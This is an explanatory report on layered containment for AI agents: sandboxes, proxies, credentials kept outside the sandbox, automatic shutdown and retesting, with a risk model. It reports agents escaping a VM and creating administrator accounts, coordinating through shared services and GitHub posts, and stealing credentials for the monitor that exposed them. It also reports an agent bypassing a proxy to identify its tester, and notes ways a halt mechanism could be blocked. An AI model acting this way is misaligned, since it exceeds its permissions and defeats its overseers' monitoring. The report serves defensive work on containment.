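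### Established parts and home-made ones

Anthropic's experience is a warning against writing a custom layer so that it shares nothing with the others. The hypervisors, system-call filters and gVisor in its products have been dependable, while components its own engineers wrote have failed, including the network proxy that let files out of Cowork. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders also reported three flaws in Claude Code in which the program acted on material in a project before the user had agreed to trust it. Anthropic's explanation is that well-resourced attackers had been testing gVisor and the filters long before AI agents existed.

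The comparison is less clear for the proxy, because a widely used proxy with the same list of approved addresses would also have let the upload through. Home-made components also tend to have a harder job, because they contain a product's own rules about who may do what, whereas a hypervisor does much the same job everywhere. Long use doesn't guarantee security either, since the Trail of Bits agent broke out through QEMU and KVM, which have been in wide use for well over a decade.

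The sensible compromise is to combine established components of different kinds and focus review on the code that connects them. Anthropic did this before launching code execution in its chat service.

### Rules enforced outside the guest

An agent with administrator rights in a virtual machine (VM) can switch off any network rule that the VM enforces on itself. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026), a design for running coding agents on ordinary computers, therefore concludes that rules meant to survive a complete takeover of the VM have to be enforced outside it. In METR's most restricted setup, the VM has no network card and can reach the outside only through a proxy. The proxy allows only sites whose exact names are on a list, and an administrator inside the VM can't add to that list.

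This removes the guest's kernel as a common cause of failure but leaves the host's. Abdollahi and colleagues try to remove the host's kernel as a common cause too, by moving the policy checks, credentials and logs into a confidential VM, whose memory the processor shields even from the host's operating system. Enforcement should then continue after an agent has taken over both its sandbox and the host. The design still relies on the processor and the code in the confidential VM, and has to route the agent's requests along a new path.

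The main drawback of a strong boundary is reduced visibility, as Anthropic found when Cowork's VM kept customers' intrusion detection software from monitoring activity inside it. The company advises others building similar products to discuss this with customers early. Companies whose legal obligations depend on monitoring every computer may prefer a weaker boundary that leaves activity visible. They have to choose between lowering p, the chance that the layer fails, and raising d, the chance that a failed attempt ends the run.

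METR's restricted microVMs recover some visibility by not starting a program until a recorder has logged it, which can slow them down. With half a processor core, a script that started one program after another managed about 35 a second, compared with about 410 without the wait. With 64 such scripts running at once, the wait made no difference. The VM halts if the recorder loses an entry, so a recorder failure should stop the agent instead of leaving it unobserved. But the halt happens inside the VM, so an agent that took over the guest's kernel could presumably prevent it.

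### Less code to attack

Removing code also removes flaws that nobody has found yet. In the time it had, the Trail of Bits agent escaped from an ordinary VM but not from Firecracker, which has far fewer features.

A microVM doesn't guarantee a small attack surface, though. Andronchik and Lokhmakov took 14 kernel features associated with past attacks and counted how many a program could reach in each sandbox. They found 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 in microsandbox, 12 in Arrakis, and 11 in Daytona, which uses ordinary containers. Products of the same type can therefore differ a great deal. The counts don't show that Arrakis is weaker than Daytona, because a reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and in a microVM it may lead only to the guest's kernel.

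A small engine such as libkrun may have no published flaws only because it is untested. None of the five products combined a microVM with continuous public fuzzing.

A stripped-down layer can rule out important work. None of METR's hardened layers can give a sandbox access to a GPU, the kind of chip that most AI research needs, so any part of a test that requires one has to run in an ordinary container. To compensate, METR suggests blocking internet access, monitoring more closely or requiring human approval of actions.

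Every added layer is itself more code. Let P be the chance that the existing stack fails, r the chance that a new layer fails against attacks that beat the existing stack, and a the chance that the new layer's own code opens another route out. The chance of failure is then roughly

P′ ≈ rP + a

If P is 1%, r is 50% and a is 0.1%, the new layer lowers the risk from 1% to 0.6%. But if P is already as low as 0.1%, the same layer raises the risk to 0.15%. Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which another nested layer never increases the risk, has no term for a. OpenAI's package service is a good example of this added risk, because it was meant to make direct internet access unnecessary but became the way out.

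### Nothing shared between runs

When many agents work at once, a shared credential or a service they can all write to lets one agent's progress help the rest. OpenAI removed the shared credential on July 5–6 but left the service, and agents had a new message board within days. On July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created.

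*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a review of incidents at AI companies, recommends treating package stores and caches as security boundaries. It also proposes monitoring across runs for agents that start sharing information or converging on the same outside target, which a monitor that examines each run separately could miss.

Without a shared store, someone has to install the software before the run starts or provide a separate copy for each run. METR tells its users to build large datasets into the sandbox's starting image, partly because its restricted VMs can transfer only about 8.6 gigabytes in and out over their lifetime. Installing everything in advance is tolerable for a fixed test but awkward for an agent that learns midway through a job which software it needs.

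Separate runs can also affect each other through systems outside the operator's control. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent in the July tests that left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing website, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Private sandboxes can't prevent this if every run has open internet access.

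### Keys outside and narrow openings

If passwords and keys stay outside the sandbox, an agent can't find one there that opens the next layer. Fairly ordinary products now work this way. The University of Cambridge's guide for its developers, *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI*, explains that when a user signs in to Claude from inside the sandbox, the login token stays on the host. Cowork also keeps the user's credentials on the host, and gives the VM a single-session token with reduced permissions. Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's own login.

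*Tracekit Box* specifies that a proxy should add the real key in one fixed place in a request, and only for exact addresses. The proxy should block any request where the key or its placeholder appears elsewhere, and delete the key from replies in case a server sends it back. These checks work only on traffic the proxy can read. A proxy that holds everybody's keys and reads their traffic is also an attractive target, so operators replace many small risks with a larger one that they can at least guard closely.

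An agent can also misuse a key it can't see, because the proxy adds the key to any request that meets its rules. Those rules therefore have to be narrow too. One way to narrow them is to approve particular operations rather than whole addresses. Anthropic's fix for the Cowork leak instead checks whose token each request carries.

The connection to the model's provider is easy to overlook. An agent in a sealed sandbox might still reach the internet through it, because many providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR advises treating these tools as network access. Operators of its platform can reject requests that use them, including requests that refer to a file by web address. But all the tests in a set share one access token for the model, so this restriction can't vary within a set.

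### Alarms that act without waiting

An alarm that ends the run makes stacked layers far more valuable, but much of that value depends on how quickly the run ends. Suppose an agent tries to get through the next layer every ten minutes, with a 1% chance of success each time. In the five and a half hours between the July 19 alert and the start of OpenAI's shutdown, the agent would have 33 attempts and a 28% chance of getting through. If the shutdown had started half an hour after the alert, it would have had three attempts and a 3% chance.

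Under OpenAI's new procedure, people who receive a serious alert from its monitors are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, responders let the test continue even though they knew the alert was real. The new rule would have called for a pause. OpenAI is also working on tools that would end a test if nobody responds.

An alarm must be able to trigger a shutdown without relying on anything the agent might control. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* recommends that logging and shutdown systems use accounts and machines the agent cannot reach. On July 19, agents obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had exposed them, which is the kind of access this separation is meant to prevent.

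Some automatic stops don't need to judge what the agent intends. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* limits how many times an agent may change any one object, then halts the agent and calls a person. Its example is an honest agent that keeps restarting a program because of a fault elsewhere. METR's platform terminates a VM that moves too much data. An agent would find it hard to talk its way past such limits, but it can easily stay below them, and they also end some honest jobs. For an operator running thousands of agents, false alarms may be the main obstacle to automatic shutdown.

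### Testing the stack again after each change

OpenAI notes that a safe configuration can develop gaps through several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks, none of which looks relevant to security. Tests of individual layers are likely to miss such gaps, as they would have missed the setting that switched off four of Daytona's protections.

Repairs also need testing. AISI added a proxy to conceal its addresses, and so its identity, from an agent under test. The agent bypassed the proxy and identified the institute.

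Testing for rare failures takes a lot of work because the count of attempts without a failure restarts after every significant change. Showing a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 takes about 4,600 such attempts, so a stack that changed weekly would need one roughly every two minutes. OpenAI plans to automate the work by having its own models attack its research environments continuously.

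This should find what current models can exploit reasonably well. It will be less informative about the next model, which may find flaws that its predecessors missed, as Mythos Preview did with the browser sandbox in ExploitBench. Operators therefore have to repeat the tests when the attacker changes, even if the stack stays the same.

Alongside testing, METR uses a precaution that takes less work. Its platform rejects any sandbox setting that nobody has reviewed, so an update that introduces a new option causes a visible error instead of quietly weakening the isolation. The platform checks the final configuration, after other programs could have modified it, and rejects privileged containers like Daytona's. If it can't provide the isolation that a strict test requires, the test doesn't start. However, a harmless update can block routine work until someone approves it.

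Even this platform has an untested safeguard. METR acknowledges that it has never triggered the halt that should follow a lost record, and that no alarm covers it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* provides even less evidence. It counts three independent enforcement points against one attack, but it evaluates them only by reasoning through scenarios, so their independence is an assumption.

### Separate machines

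AISI's guidance for people who test AI models rates isolation on three scales: tooling (what the model can run), host (how well the sandbox protects the machine beneath it), and network (what the model can contact). Andronchik and Lokhmakov used these scales to define the threat in their study. The toolkit's plugins range from ordinary containers to full virtual machines for high-risk tests, and the AISI engineering playbook repeats the principle of matching containment to risk.

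The July tests show why one overall rating would be misleading. The agents ran in virtual machines and none tried to break out, but all 19 unsanctioned actions went through the open internet connection. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is building monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It concludes that containment should not depend on the model's restraint.

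The strongest option is a separate machine or cluster with no connection to anything else. It removes the shared kernel, processor and package service. METR suggests dedicated infrastructure as one option for tests that need a GPU and run untrusted code, but dedicated machines can still have network connections.

Complete disconnection rules out a lot of work. Most companies use models that run on the provider's servers, so their agents can't work offline. Only the developer, or someone with a downloadable model and enough hardware, can run a powerful agent offline. Many of AISI's tests also require outside services, such as websites and code repositories, and a coding assistant needs access to its user's project.

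Disconnection makes most sense for testing the hacking skills of the most capable models, particularly when the developer has switched off their safety filters. Even then, people have to carry software in and results out, and someone has to check that the network is disconnected, which nobody did at Irregular. OpenAI went further with the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in and stopped running it altogether on July 25.

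### More layers or better ones

Red Hat, which sells a container platform, argues for more layers in *Every layer counts* (2026). It describes six and advises designers to assume at each one that the layer above has already failed. Its reasoning, which is right for an outer layer, is that some attack will eventually succeed, so a stack should limit the damage when that happens.

But counting six layers overstates the protection. Only three isolate anything, and one of those was still planned when Red Hat published the article in May 2026. Another of the six is a testing programme, which finds weaknesses but doesn't itself stop an attack. Red Hat also presents having all six in one platform as an advantage. This makes them easier to install, but it also means they share a supplier and a set of defaults.

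Trail of Bits puts more weight on the quality of the layer. It recommends a VM designed to be small and kept up to date, because an ordinary VM exposes too much code. If an attacker loses nothing by failing, the total number of attempts needed is the sum of those needed for each layer, so one very strong layer can give more protection than several mediocre ones. But relying on one layer makes everything depend on one piece of software. Trail of Bits also recommends limited permissions, active monitoring, time limits and a clean environment for each use, rather than the VM alone.

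The two sides disagree less about principles than about where the next hour of work should go. Strengthening the existing layers so that they stop a share h of the attacks that now get through lowers the risk from P to (1 − h)P. Adding a layer gives rP + a. The new layer is therefore the better choice only if

r + a/P < 1 − h

Suppose P is 1% and the operator could halve it by patching faster and removing unused features. To do better, a new layer that adds a 0.1% risk of its own would have to stop more than 60% of the attacks that get through the existing stack. A microVM around a bare container may well stop that many. A second filter enforced by the same kernel probably won't, because an attacker who has taken over that kernel can switch off both filters.

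Nobody has measured r for nested isolation layers, so operators have to judge it from what the layers share. For someone running agents in ordinary containers, the best next step is probably to add a boundary of a different kind. Someone who already has a container, a microVM and a network filter outside both will usually gain more from patching faster, narrowing the openings and adding an alarm that ends the run than from another layer.
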